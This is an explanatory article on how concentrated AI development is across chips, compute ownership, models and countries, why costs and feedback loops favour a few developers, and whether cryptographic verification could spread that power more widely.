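# Concentration of power in AI development and whether cryptographic verification can counter it

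## What do concentrated power in AI and cryptographic verification mean?

A small number of companies in a small number of countries build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and they depend on a handful of suppliers for their chips and data centres. People who write about the concentration of power in AI are describing this situation, and they worry that a few firms or governments could come to make decisions that used to belong to everyone else. Cryptographic verification is a family of mathematical techniques for checking a claim about data or a computation without having to trust whoever makes it. A number of technologists, many of them from the cryptocurrency world, believe these techniques could distribute power over AI much more widely.

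"Power" and "concentration" both carry several meanings in this debate, and an argument that works for one meaning can fail for another.

### What there is to control

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. A developer trains the model by running it on enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. Running the finished model to answer a user's question is called inference. Both training and inference require compute, or computing capacity, which is measured in chips or arithmetic operations.

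Training a large model takes far more compute at one time than running one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the overlap between AI and cryptocurrency technology, reports that training can occupy tens of thousands of graphics processors at once. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips are enough to run DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, so a university can run a model it could not have trained.

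Whoever holds a model's weights can run and alter it. Frontier developers, the organisations that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, often keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, so customers can send questions and receive answers without holding the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run it privately, retrain it for a special purpose or remove its safeguards, and the original developer cannot take it back. However, they would still need the compute to train its successor.

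### Markets, models and people

Economists' standard measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each layer of the industry. Use of frontier models scored about 1,150, equivalent to eight or nine equal firms and well under the 1,800 above which United States agencies call a market highly concentrated. Advanced packaging, a late step in making an AI chip, scored 8,100 because one firm does close to ninety percent of it.

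Low concentration in model usage does not establish that the model market is competitive or that chips are the only worry. Usage shares measure how customers divide among providers, not who has the best model. If one developer kept a system far ahead of all others for its own staff while a dozen rivals shared the mass market, the index would stay low. A high index can also mislead. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that it may only mean that efficient firms have won customers, so one has to ask why concentration rose. The index is most informative where buyers have no substitute, as with packaging.

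Control over the most capable models is therefore different from market share. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, distinguishes between spreading the ability to use a technology and spreading the ability to modify and control it. By this standard, a technology can reach nearly everyone while only a few organizations control it. A farmer who bought a tractor in 1950 could drive it, take it apart and weld new parts onto it. A subscriber to a hosted AI model can only use it. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) points out that the provider sets the prices, quotas, choice of models and terms of service.

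Lin and Zhang propose a network of privately owned graphics cards that would sell inference to strangers. They divide control more finely, into owning the machines, recording what happened, judging whether the work was good, and releasing the money. Handing over one of these powers does not hand over the rest. For example, a thousand households could own all the machines while a single company kept the records, judged the work and released every payment.

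Most of the worry is about power over other people's decisions. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes several political scientists' accounts, which differ on what counts as power. Robert Dahl measured one person's power over another by how far the first can get the second to do things they would not otherwise do. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added the power to prevent the weaker party from ever being offered certain options. Steven Lukes added the power to shape what the weaker party wants, which leaves that party with no grievance.

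*Digital Domination* (2025) applies the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination to AI. Under this definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. The weaker party's behaviour does not have to change. A hospital that relies on one AI provider is dominated in this sense if the provider could cut it off tomorrow for any reason and answer to nobody, however well the provider treats it. Impunity is the part of the definition that matters most for verification, because a check that exposes misconduct may lead to consequences for the provider even if it leaves the provider able to interfere.

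How does a large market share turn into power of this sort? Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, uses the term private governance for the point at which a firm's contracts and technical choices start to work like public rules. Terms of service can determine which research a laboratory may do, for instance, or whether it keeps its account. The risk to people's rights is greatest, in Marciniak's view, when four conditions coincide:

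- the service is important to economic or social life;
- the provider is hard to replace;
- its decisions are opaque;
- the people affected have no effective way to get a decision reviewed.

On this view, a firm's size alone is not wrong. A huge firm meets at most one of the four criteria if its customers can easily leave and can inspect and appeal its decisions.

Stead and Hobbs focus on extreme concentration, which they define as a situation where AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Today's market shares alone do not establish any of these conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. It adds that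 wide diffusion is not automatically safe either.

### Hashes, signatures, commitments and proofs

The cryptographic side of the subject rests on a few tools, and their purposes are easier to grasp than their workings.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and it changes completely if anyone alters the data even slightly. Two people on the phone can confirm that they have the same 500-page contract by reading each other the hash of their copy, which is one line of characters.

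A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved a particular message. Before installing a software update, a phone checks the signature to confirm that the update comes from the manufacturer.

A commitment fixes a piece of data, usually without revealing it, so that any later change can be detected. It works like a sealed bid, which the bidder cannot change after hearing the rival bids.

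In cryptographic verification, a proof convinces a verifier that a prover carried out a stated computation correctly, normally with much less effort than repeating the computation. If the proof reveals nothing else about the private inputs, it is a zero-knowledge proof. For example, a shopper could prove to a shopkeeper that she is over eighteen without disclosing her date of birth.

Many of the proposals also involve a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. Anyone can add entries under shared rules, but no single party can secretly rewrite the record. Proofs do not need a blockchain, because a company can prove something directly to one customer. Doing so does not make the company less centralised.

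A single job in Lin and Zhang's network uses most of these tools. Before computing starts, the matching service signs a job description that contains the price, a hash of the model's weights, and a commitment to the customer's input. The customer and the owner of the graphics card each keep a copy, so the service cannot change the deal afterwards. The owner runs the model and returns the answer. The owner and the service then both sign a receipt that includes a hash of the answer. The receipt goes into a public log whose entries cannot be changed or removed.

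These measures show who agreed to what and expose an operator who hides or rewrites records, but they do not show that the owner ran the model named in the contract. The owner could have run a smaller, cheaper model and signed a valid receipt for its answer. Guarding against this requires a proof of the computation or some other check on the work. Lin and Zhang rely mainly on random audits, and an owner who fails one forfeits unpaid earnings.

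### The case for verification

Buterin set out the supporters' case in a 2025 essay on the importance of openness and verifiability. As health care, money and voting come to run on digital technology, people have to place more trust in devices and programs they did not make. Buterin argues that even the possibility of a hidden back door does harm, because it leads people to judge technology by whether someone they already trust built it, which shuts out newcomers and outsiders. He proposes that technology be open, so that anyone may study, reuse and modify it, and verifiable, ideally by the people who use it. Openness alone is not enough, because published code gives little assurance to people who cannot tell whether the machine they are using runs it.

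The Ethereum Foundation's *The Promise of Ethereum* (2026) similarly argues that more and more of life depends on systems that people cannot inspect or meaningfully leave, and that the spread of AI makes this problem more pressing. The editorial *Counterweights and Complementarities* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) goes further, presenting blockchain as a counterweight to AI. It argues that AI tends towards centralisation because large corporations monopolise data and computing resources, whereas blockchain lets people cooperate without an intermediary. It particularly emphasises zero-knowledge machine learning, which lets others verify an AI computation without seeing the data behind it.

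Put as an argument, the case runs roughly like this:

1. Some of the concentration in AI exists because people cannot check one another, and so they turn to a central party that they trust or have to put up with.
2. Mathematics can take the place of that trust.
3. Parties who can check one another need no central authority between them.
4. So the power which that authority held can pass to many hands.

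Supporters of cryptographic verification have a favourite precedent in Bitcoin, which has let strangers keep a common ledger of payments since 2009 without a bank in charge. Lin and Zhang, who share the supporters' ambition, explain why the precedent does not carry over directly to AI. Bitcoin's computing work is hard to do but trivial to check, whereas the obvious way to check an AI model's answer is to run the model again, which takes about as much computation as the first run. Zero-knowledge proofs make the answer easy to check, but they require a great deal of extra computation from the prover.

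It is also unclear how far cryptographic verification can replace trust. Allen and colleagues consider a blockchain entry stating that a certain model received a certain question and gave a certain answer. The entry does not prove that this happened. A cryptographic proof could, but it would not show whether the model is trustworthy. A published hash of an open-weight model has a more limited use, which is to let users confirm that they have the authentic version, regardless of its quality.

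The supporters are more cautious about doing without a central authority than their slogans suggest. Li and colleagues concede that using a blockchain does not guarantee decentralisation, which depends on design, governance and implementation. Lin and Zhang want a single operator to be responsible for the service at first, then give up its powers one at a time.

### Cost pressures and trust pressures

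The word "some" in the first premise matters a lot because concentration has at least two kinds of cause, and verification applies to them very differently.

A cost pressure pushes towards concentration because AI development needs something expensive or scarce. Li and colleagues cite a reported training cost of more than $100 million for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that if costs keep climbing to hundreds of billions of dollars, that trend alone will leave frontier training to a tiny number of actors. This trend does not depend on distrust between developers, and proof that a competitor trained its model honestly would not help a developer afford a data centre. Buterin's model of how growth can favour whoever is already largest does not depend on distrust either.

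Lack of trust pushes AI towards concentration because parties cannot see what others do. Lin and Zhang think this holds back small suppliers of inference. They note that compute is already spread across gamers' PCs, designers' workstations and laboratories, and that much of it stands idle for long stretches of the day, but "what is missing is trust." The owner of a distant machine who is paid to run a large model has a reason to substitute a small one, and researchers have caught sellers making deceptive claims of this kind. Cautious customers therefore go to big companies with reputations to protect.

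Imagining that anyone could check anyone else's computation instantly and for free helps separate the two pressures. Customers would have much less reason to avoid a stranger's graphics card, but the firm that packages nearly all the advanced chips would lose nothing. Large training runs would stay mostly where they are, because scattered machines have to exchange huge amounts of data over slow connections. Allen and colleagues describe the belief that decentralisation inherently makes AI cheaper as a misconception in the field. A lower hourly price per processor can still mean a higher total bill, though they expect small jobs to be cheaper.

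Many real cases mix trust and cost pressures. Two hospitals may keep their patient records separate because neither can check what the other would do with them, which is a trust pressure, but also because cleaning and labelling the records is expensive, which is a cost pressure. Li and colleagues treat data and computing resources together as monopolies that blockchain could loosen, but their case looks much stronger for data. The pressures can also turn into each other. For example, if a proof costs more than the premium a trusted company charges, the trust pressure becomes a cost pressure, and customers will keep paying the company.

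Supporters of verification see three ways to spread power. One is for many owners to pool their machines, data or money to run or train models, with checks on each contribution replacing a trusted operator. This is the most direct challenge to the large firms, and it confronts the cost pressures directly.

Another is to hold developers to account. Developers keep their compute and weights, but they have to show outsiders that they did what they said, for example that the model they serve to the public is the one an auditor examined. In Pettit's terms, they keep their capacity to interfere but lose some of their impunity.

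The remaining route is to make agreements between rival companies or states checkable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes international bodies modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also proposes a joint project of the United States and its allies, which by the paper's own account could reduce the number of frontier efforts from perhaps four to perhaps one. If rivals could verify one another's restraint, they might feel less need to combine their efforts in such a project. However, a proof covers only the computation submitted for checking, so an agreement would also need a way to find undeclared machines.

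## How concentrated is AI development today?

How concentrated AI development looks depends heavily on whether one counts chips, data centres, models or countries. Five American companies own about 70% of the world's AI compute, and one firm packages nearly all of the advanced chips. Yet anyone can download a model that scores about as well as the best one on sale three months earlier.

Most available figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips, money and models behind AI. It measures compute in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second divided by the number for Nvidia's H100, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The conversion doesn't include differences in memory and software, so Epoch AI considers it approximate and most reliable for training.

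### Chips

Chip design has more competitors than advanced packaging, where Akimitsu measured a near-monopoly. Epoch AI estimates that chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei provide the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power.

Shipments of Google's chips are growing especially fast. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent in computing power to 2 million H100s. Epoch AI calculates that this was double the computing power shipped in the previous quarter, partly because the newer chips are more powerful.

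Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, conclude that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia. They multiply the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip. In a fuller report for Epoch AI, they expect rising Chinese production to ease Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds an AI processor, by 2028. The performance of each chip would then start to become the tighter limit. Nvidia would still have eleven times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much compute out of each gigabyte, which puts Huawei's output at about one percent of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

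### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. The same estimate sometimes appears as "over two-thirds", the wording of an April 2026 headline in *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject.

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them indirectly. It works out total sales from chip makers' earnings statements, analysts' estimates and press reports, then uses similar evidence to assign the chips to owners. It leaves out chips smuggled into China, and it generally counts a chip once the maker has booked the sale, which can be months before anyone switches it on. Epoch AI puts a significant minority of the chips in a category called "Other".

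Google is the largest owner, mainly because it designs its own chips. At the end of 2025 it held about a quarter of the world total, or roughly five million of twenty million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Meta held about 10 percent. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together held the rest of the 71 percent, which is a little over a third of the world total.

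### Who uses it

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers, own very little of the computing hardware they use. OpenAI has mostly rented from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Google and Meta own their chips, but their AI laboratories get only part of them. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta needs many chips to choose the posts and advertisements its users see.

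Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that the five frontier developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It put OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 percent. The compute these five didn't use probably went to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and other kinds of AI such as image generators and recommendation systems.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives firmer numbers for the same date. They cover research, training and inference. They are based on developers' disclosures of electrical power or, where there are none, on financial filings, analysts' estimates and studies of individual data centres.

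| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The share of the world's compute this represents depends on how many of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38 percent of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and they used half. The May conclusion therefore holds comfortably with the shorter delay but is borderline with the longer one.

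No developer has a clear lead in the table. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap almost entirely, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among its businesses. The order may also have changed since. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold each year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. It put Anthropic's spending in the third quarter at nearly $10 billion.

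If the leading developers' compute keeps growing faster than the industry's, compute use will become more concentrated. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch AI, two developers that together have 20 percent of the world's compute, growing a third faster than the total, would have about 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI doubts that such growth could last without an economic transformation, since spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

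Figures on who uses computing power show who can train a large model now, but ownership figures are needed to see who could later deny them access. Anthropic, for example, rents from Google and agreed in 2026 to rent an entire data centre from SpaceX, so it depends on two companies that develop competing models.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

In its review of 2025, the newsletter Interconnects counted only four substantive providers of closed models, whose weights are private. Far more developers released open-weight models, though a few of these models had most of the users. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026, closed models held the top four places on a widely used index of test scores and open models the next four.

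The usual measure of how far open-weight models trail closed ones is the time since a closed model first performed as well as the best open-weight model. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the lag averaged 3.5 months (90 percent range 1.1 to 5.3), using an index that combines many benchmark tests. In May 2026 it repeated the analysis for the year so far and found a lag of four months.

Both estimates use a lenient standard, counting an open model as caught up if its score is close enough to the closed model's that the difference could be noise. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, its four-month estimate rose to six months.

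The choice of tests matters at least as much. A separate 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how long open models took to pass each score that a closed model had passed. The lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. This is probably because open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to the public tests, which would make the public figures understate the lag. The private figures may overstate it, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

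Measures of the gap between open and closed models can differ widely, as they do for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024. On Epoch AI's index, it matched the best closed model of the day. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a different index and finds it 71 days behind, which is the time since OpenAI had released GPT-4o. On the four-benchmark average in SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up*, no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 arrived that December, seven months after GPT-4o.

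The most recent general figure also comes from Raschka. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and a closed model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Kimi had not changed, but this method adds a day to the lag every day until someone releases a better open model. Lags measured on release day will therefore look shorter than averages over several months, such as Epoch's from May.

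The lag is longer for some skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months on tests of computer hacking and security. In July 2026, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months for offensive hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi had matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks. Kimi was therefore about five months behind when its weights came out, more than twice its lag on Raschka's general index.

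On this evidence, the best open models seem to lag the best closed ones by three to six months on general tests, and by more on private tests and perhaps in real work. The true gap could be larger for two reasons. These comparisons leave out models that developers have built but not released, and Epoch AI notes that the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable systems. The comparisons also measure the age of the closed model that today's best open model equals, rather than how long an open model will take to equal today's best closed one.

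Open weights also come from a small group of companies, which could stop publishing them. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison is Ergo, which is 177 days behind and comes from Amazon, one of the five hyperscalers.

### The United States and China

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China (including the chips China makes itself), and the remaining 18 percent or so in all other countries. Epoch AI derived these shares in October 2026 from customs records and estimates of domestic production. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), the writer Dan Wang similarly puts US capacity at about seven times China's.

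Chinese developers can use more compute than these shares suggest. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about two million. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, about one million H100-equivalents in 2026 according to a *South China Morning Post* report relayed by ServerNews in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). If that is right, renting adds perhaps 50% to the compute Chinese developers have at home, although the two figures are a year apart.

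The difference in scale is easiest to see in single buildings. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in China. They counted its cooling units in satellite images, then estimated how much heat the units could remove and so how much computing equipment they could serve. Four buildings had enough cooling for dense racks of AI chips. Water vapour above a cooling tower and the blurred colours of moving fans suggested that the site was running, though one of the four buildings showed no signs of operation yet.

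Cottier and Bye then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips would have filled the racks. They estimated the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The range is wide because outsiders cannot see the racks, but even its upper end is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still far below Colossus 2's capacity today.

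The United States and China are much closer in models than in compute. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, while on Raschka's index, China's Kimi is about three months behind the best model sold to the public. China leads in open-weight models, with Kimi's score about three months ahead of Ergo's. But in October 2026 Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earned about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

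### The most concentrated and the most contested layers

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index gives a rough comparison of concentration across layers. The scores for packaging and model use come from Akimitsu. The other two follow from the shares above, assuming that no company outside the five hyperscalers owns more than 5 percent of the world's compute.

| Layer | Index score | Equal-sized holders with the same score |
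|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Location of compute, by country, since 2022 | about 5,300 | 1.9 |
| Ownership of compute, by company, end of 2025 | about 1,150–1,600 | 6 to 9 |
| Use of frontier models, by provider | about 1,150 | 8 or 9 |

Packaging and geography are by far the most concentrated. Ownership by company scores below 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market, because no hyperscaler dominates the others. However, the score treats the five hyperscalers as independent, and all are American companies subject to the same government.

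Competition is strongest at the model layer. A handful of closed developers have comparable amounts of compute, and open-weight developers follow within months. But most of these competitors need chips packaged by the same firm, and several of the strongest rent chips from one another or from the same few owners.

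## Why do costs and feedback loops favour a few developers?

A developer pays for a frontier model's research and training before anyone uses it. That cost is the same for a thousand users or a billion, so developers with more users pay less per user. Money, data, staff and research tools also tend to flow to developers that are already ahead. Verification alone would not remove these pressures, because they come from costs.

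### Fixed costs and natural monopoly

Suppose a developer spends F on research and training, then c to serve each unit of output, such as an hour of an AI assistant's work. If it sells q units, its average cost per unit is F/q + c, which falls as q grows.

If the fixed cost F is $10 billion, the marginal cost c is $1 per unit and total demand is 10 billion units, a single firm that serves everyone has an average cost of $2 per unit. If five equal firms split the market, each sells 2 billion units and must recover $5 of fixed cost per unit, which raises its average cost to $6. Together they spend $60 billion to supply what one firm could supply for $20 billion.

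Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more firms could. Under this formula, that is true at any level of demand because every extra firm spends another F. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. They also noted that a single model can plan holidays and check computer code with only minor changes, which lets its developer spread F over many industries. In theory, a single producer would be most efficient, though it would have a great deal of market power.

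Several firms can survive in a natural monopoly if customers pay enough to cover every firm's fixed costs. If the price is p, total demand is Q and N equal firms share the market, each firm at least breaks even if N is at most (p − c)Q/F. The market in the example supports five firms at a price of $6 and two at $3. If F rises tenfold while demand stays the same, even a single firm loses money at $6. If demand also rises tenfold, the market supports five firms again at that price.

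In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier AI systems has roughly tripled every year. Higher spending reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, but better models also enlarge the market. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear which effect will be stronger.

Size is less of an advantage when serving is expensive. If c were $20, one firm would have an average cost of $21 and each of five firms $25, a difference of 19 percent instead of 200 percent. Many customers also don't need the best model. A developer working behind the frontier can use fewer and older chips and hire from a larger pool of engineers, so its F is much smaller. Vipra and Korinek predicted a few leaders with intense competition behind them, which roughly matches today's figures on open-weight models.

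The frontier market had room for more developers than it seemed to in 2023, when GPT-4 had a clear technical lead and OpenAI had most of the customers. By November 2024, models from 16 developers had overtaken the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, according to Korinek and Vipra. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

However, they reported that prices barely covered the cost of serving customers. This resembles Bertrand competition, in which firms with nearly identical products undercut one another until the price approaches c. In the example, the price would fall to $1 and every firm would lose its entire $10 billion. Investors may accept such losses for years in the hope of controlling the market later. Online platforms went through a similar stage, which often ended in a shake-out that left one or a few dominant firms.

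### How a small advantage compounds

The formula for average cost describes a single moment, while Vitalik Buterin's essay *Balance of power* (2025) describes how a lead can grow over time. If an organisation with twice its rival's resources can make slightly more than twice as much progress, its lead grows, and a year later it might have 2.02 times its rival's resources.

This rule is easier to project if the lead is counted in doublings. A twofold lead is one doubling, a fourfold lead is two, and an eightfold lead is three. Going from 2 to 2.02 multiplies the number of doublings by about 1.0144. If that happens every year, the lead is about fourfold after 50 years and eighteenfold after 100. Steady growth of 1 percent a year would produce only a 5.4-fold lead after a century. Under Buterin's rule, the growth rate rises over time because a larger lead brings a larger advantage.

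The outcome is extremely sensitive to the first year's gain:

| Twofold lead after 1 year | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.002 | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.1 |
| 2.02 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 2.1 | 3.9 | 15 | about 1 billion |

The rule would break down long before anyone had a billionfold lead, but the table shows why people with similar intuitions about economies of scale can expect very different futures. A gain of 0.1 percent a year hardly matters in a lifetime, while a gain of 5 percent produces an overwhelming lead within a generation.

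Buterin thinks two forces limited leads for most of history. Large organisations were slow and quarrelsome, and their ideas leaked to competitors. He fears that automation is weakening the first force, and that proprietary technology, which people can use without learning how it works, is weakening the second. In the model, a small leak is enough to stop a lead from growing. Rivals have to recover about 1.4 percent of its doublings each year at the 2.02 rate, and 6.6 percent at the 2.1 rate.

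Nobody has measured either rate for AI, but there is evidence on the separate loops that would drive them.

### Revenue, data, talent and experiments

A developer with a better model can earn more, buy more compute and train an even better model. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert argues that only real revenue attracts more investment, and that investment will eventually determine who can keep improving their models quickly. He expected Chinese open-weight developers to run short of money first, possibly before the end of 2026, and thought the effects would show in their models three to nine months later.

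A major weakness of this loop is that outside capital can replace revenue. xAI caught up before it had many customers because Musk was able to raise the money. Developers also don't keep all the revenue. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell the cloud services that AI developers need, so they gain from demand for AI even when another company's model is ahead. By late 2024 Microsoft had invested close to $14 billion in OpenAI, in a deal that made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, which was developing competing models, could use this position against OpenAI.

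User data gives a leading AI developer less of an advantage than it gives a leading search engine or social network. Conversations with users can help train the next model, but in 2024 Korinek and Vipra judged that these conversations were not the main source of improvement. They cite a result by the economist Joshua Gans that learning from users can favour the firm that is behind if each additional batch of data helps much less than the one before. In that case, the firm with less data learns more from each new conversation.

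The loop may have become stronger since then. Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and adjusts according to how well it did. Lambert argues that this raises the value of seeing real work, such as the programming tasks people give Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. He calls it the first clear technical area where closed developers could pull away from open ones.

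Early developers also collected data when fewer websites blocked them. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 percent of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-gathering programs, and a new developer can expect similar treatment. It can generate artificial training data instead, but that takes compute, so it would need more chips.

Researchers prefer to work where they have the computing power to test their ideas, and developers recruit them by offering access to it. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 73 percent in 2022, which leaves universities with fewer people to teach the next generation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. But researchers can leave and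 take what they have learned to another developer, or start their own, as former OpenAI staff did when they founded Anthropic.

AI developers spend most of their compute on experiments, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one and has to be tested at scale. Some inventions also help more at larger scales. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves proportionally more compute as training runs grow, so the richest developers gained most from it. Epoch AI thinks this helps explain why Google and OpenAI, which had the most compute, made so many of the major advances, including the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

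### AI that speeds up AI research

In 2024, Korinek and Vipra described a further loop, which they called the intelligence feedback loop. A developer whose internal models are better than its competitors' can use them to build the next model faster. Its lead keeps growing as long as further progress doesn't become too much harder. Their main evidence at the time was that AI wrote about a quarter of Google's new code.

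The evidence is now much stronger. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

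Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) isolates one part of research, choosing which experiment to run next. On eight open-ended research tasks, AI models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the human experts, so it needed about 43 percent as much for the same result. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. This efficiency had doubled every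 three months since December 2025.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified answers, which may overstate the models' abilities. METR's tests suggest that the type of task matters. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person takes, is doubling about every 3.6 months. Yet when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now, the feedback loop seems to be fastest where a computer can check the result, and slower where researchers have to judge whether an idea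 is worth pursuing.

When AI speeds up research, the leading developer pulls further ahead to the extent that it keeps its best models to itself or can afford to run many more copies of them. Suppose a leader has ten times as much experimental compute as a follower. An AI that makes experiments 2.3 times as productive widens the effective gap to 23-fold if only the leader has it, but the gap stays tenfold if the follower can rent an equally good one. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the productivity gains from AI as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. It expected them to become decisive within a few years, and thought they could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

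So far, open-weight models have stayed within months of the leading models, but the gap in capability can grow even if the time lag stays the same. If the leading models now improve twice as fast as before and open-weight models still trail by four months, the gap in capability is twice as large.

### What followers can do about a tenfold gap

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI considered whether such developers could make up for the gap by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or learning from the leaders' models. Each of these helps a follower catch up only if it benefits the follower more than the leader. If a new method halves the compute both need, the gap is still tenfold.

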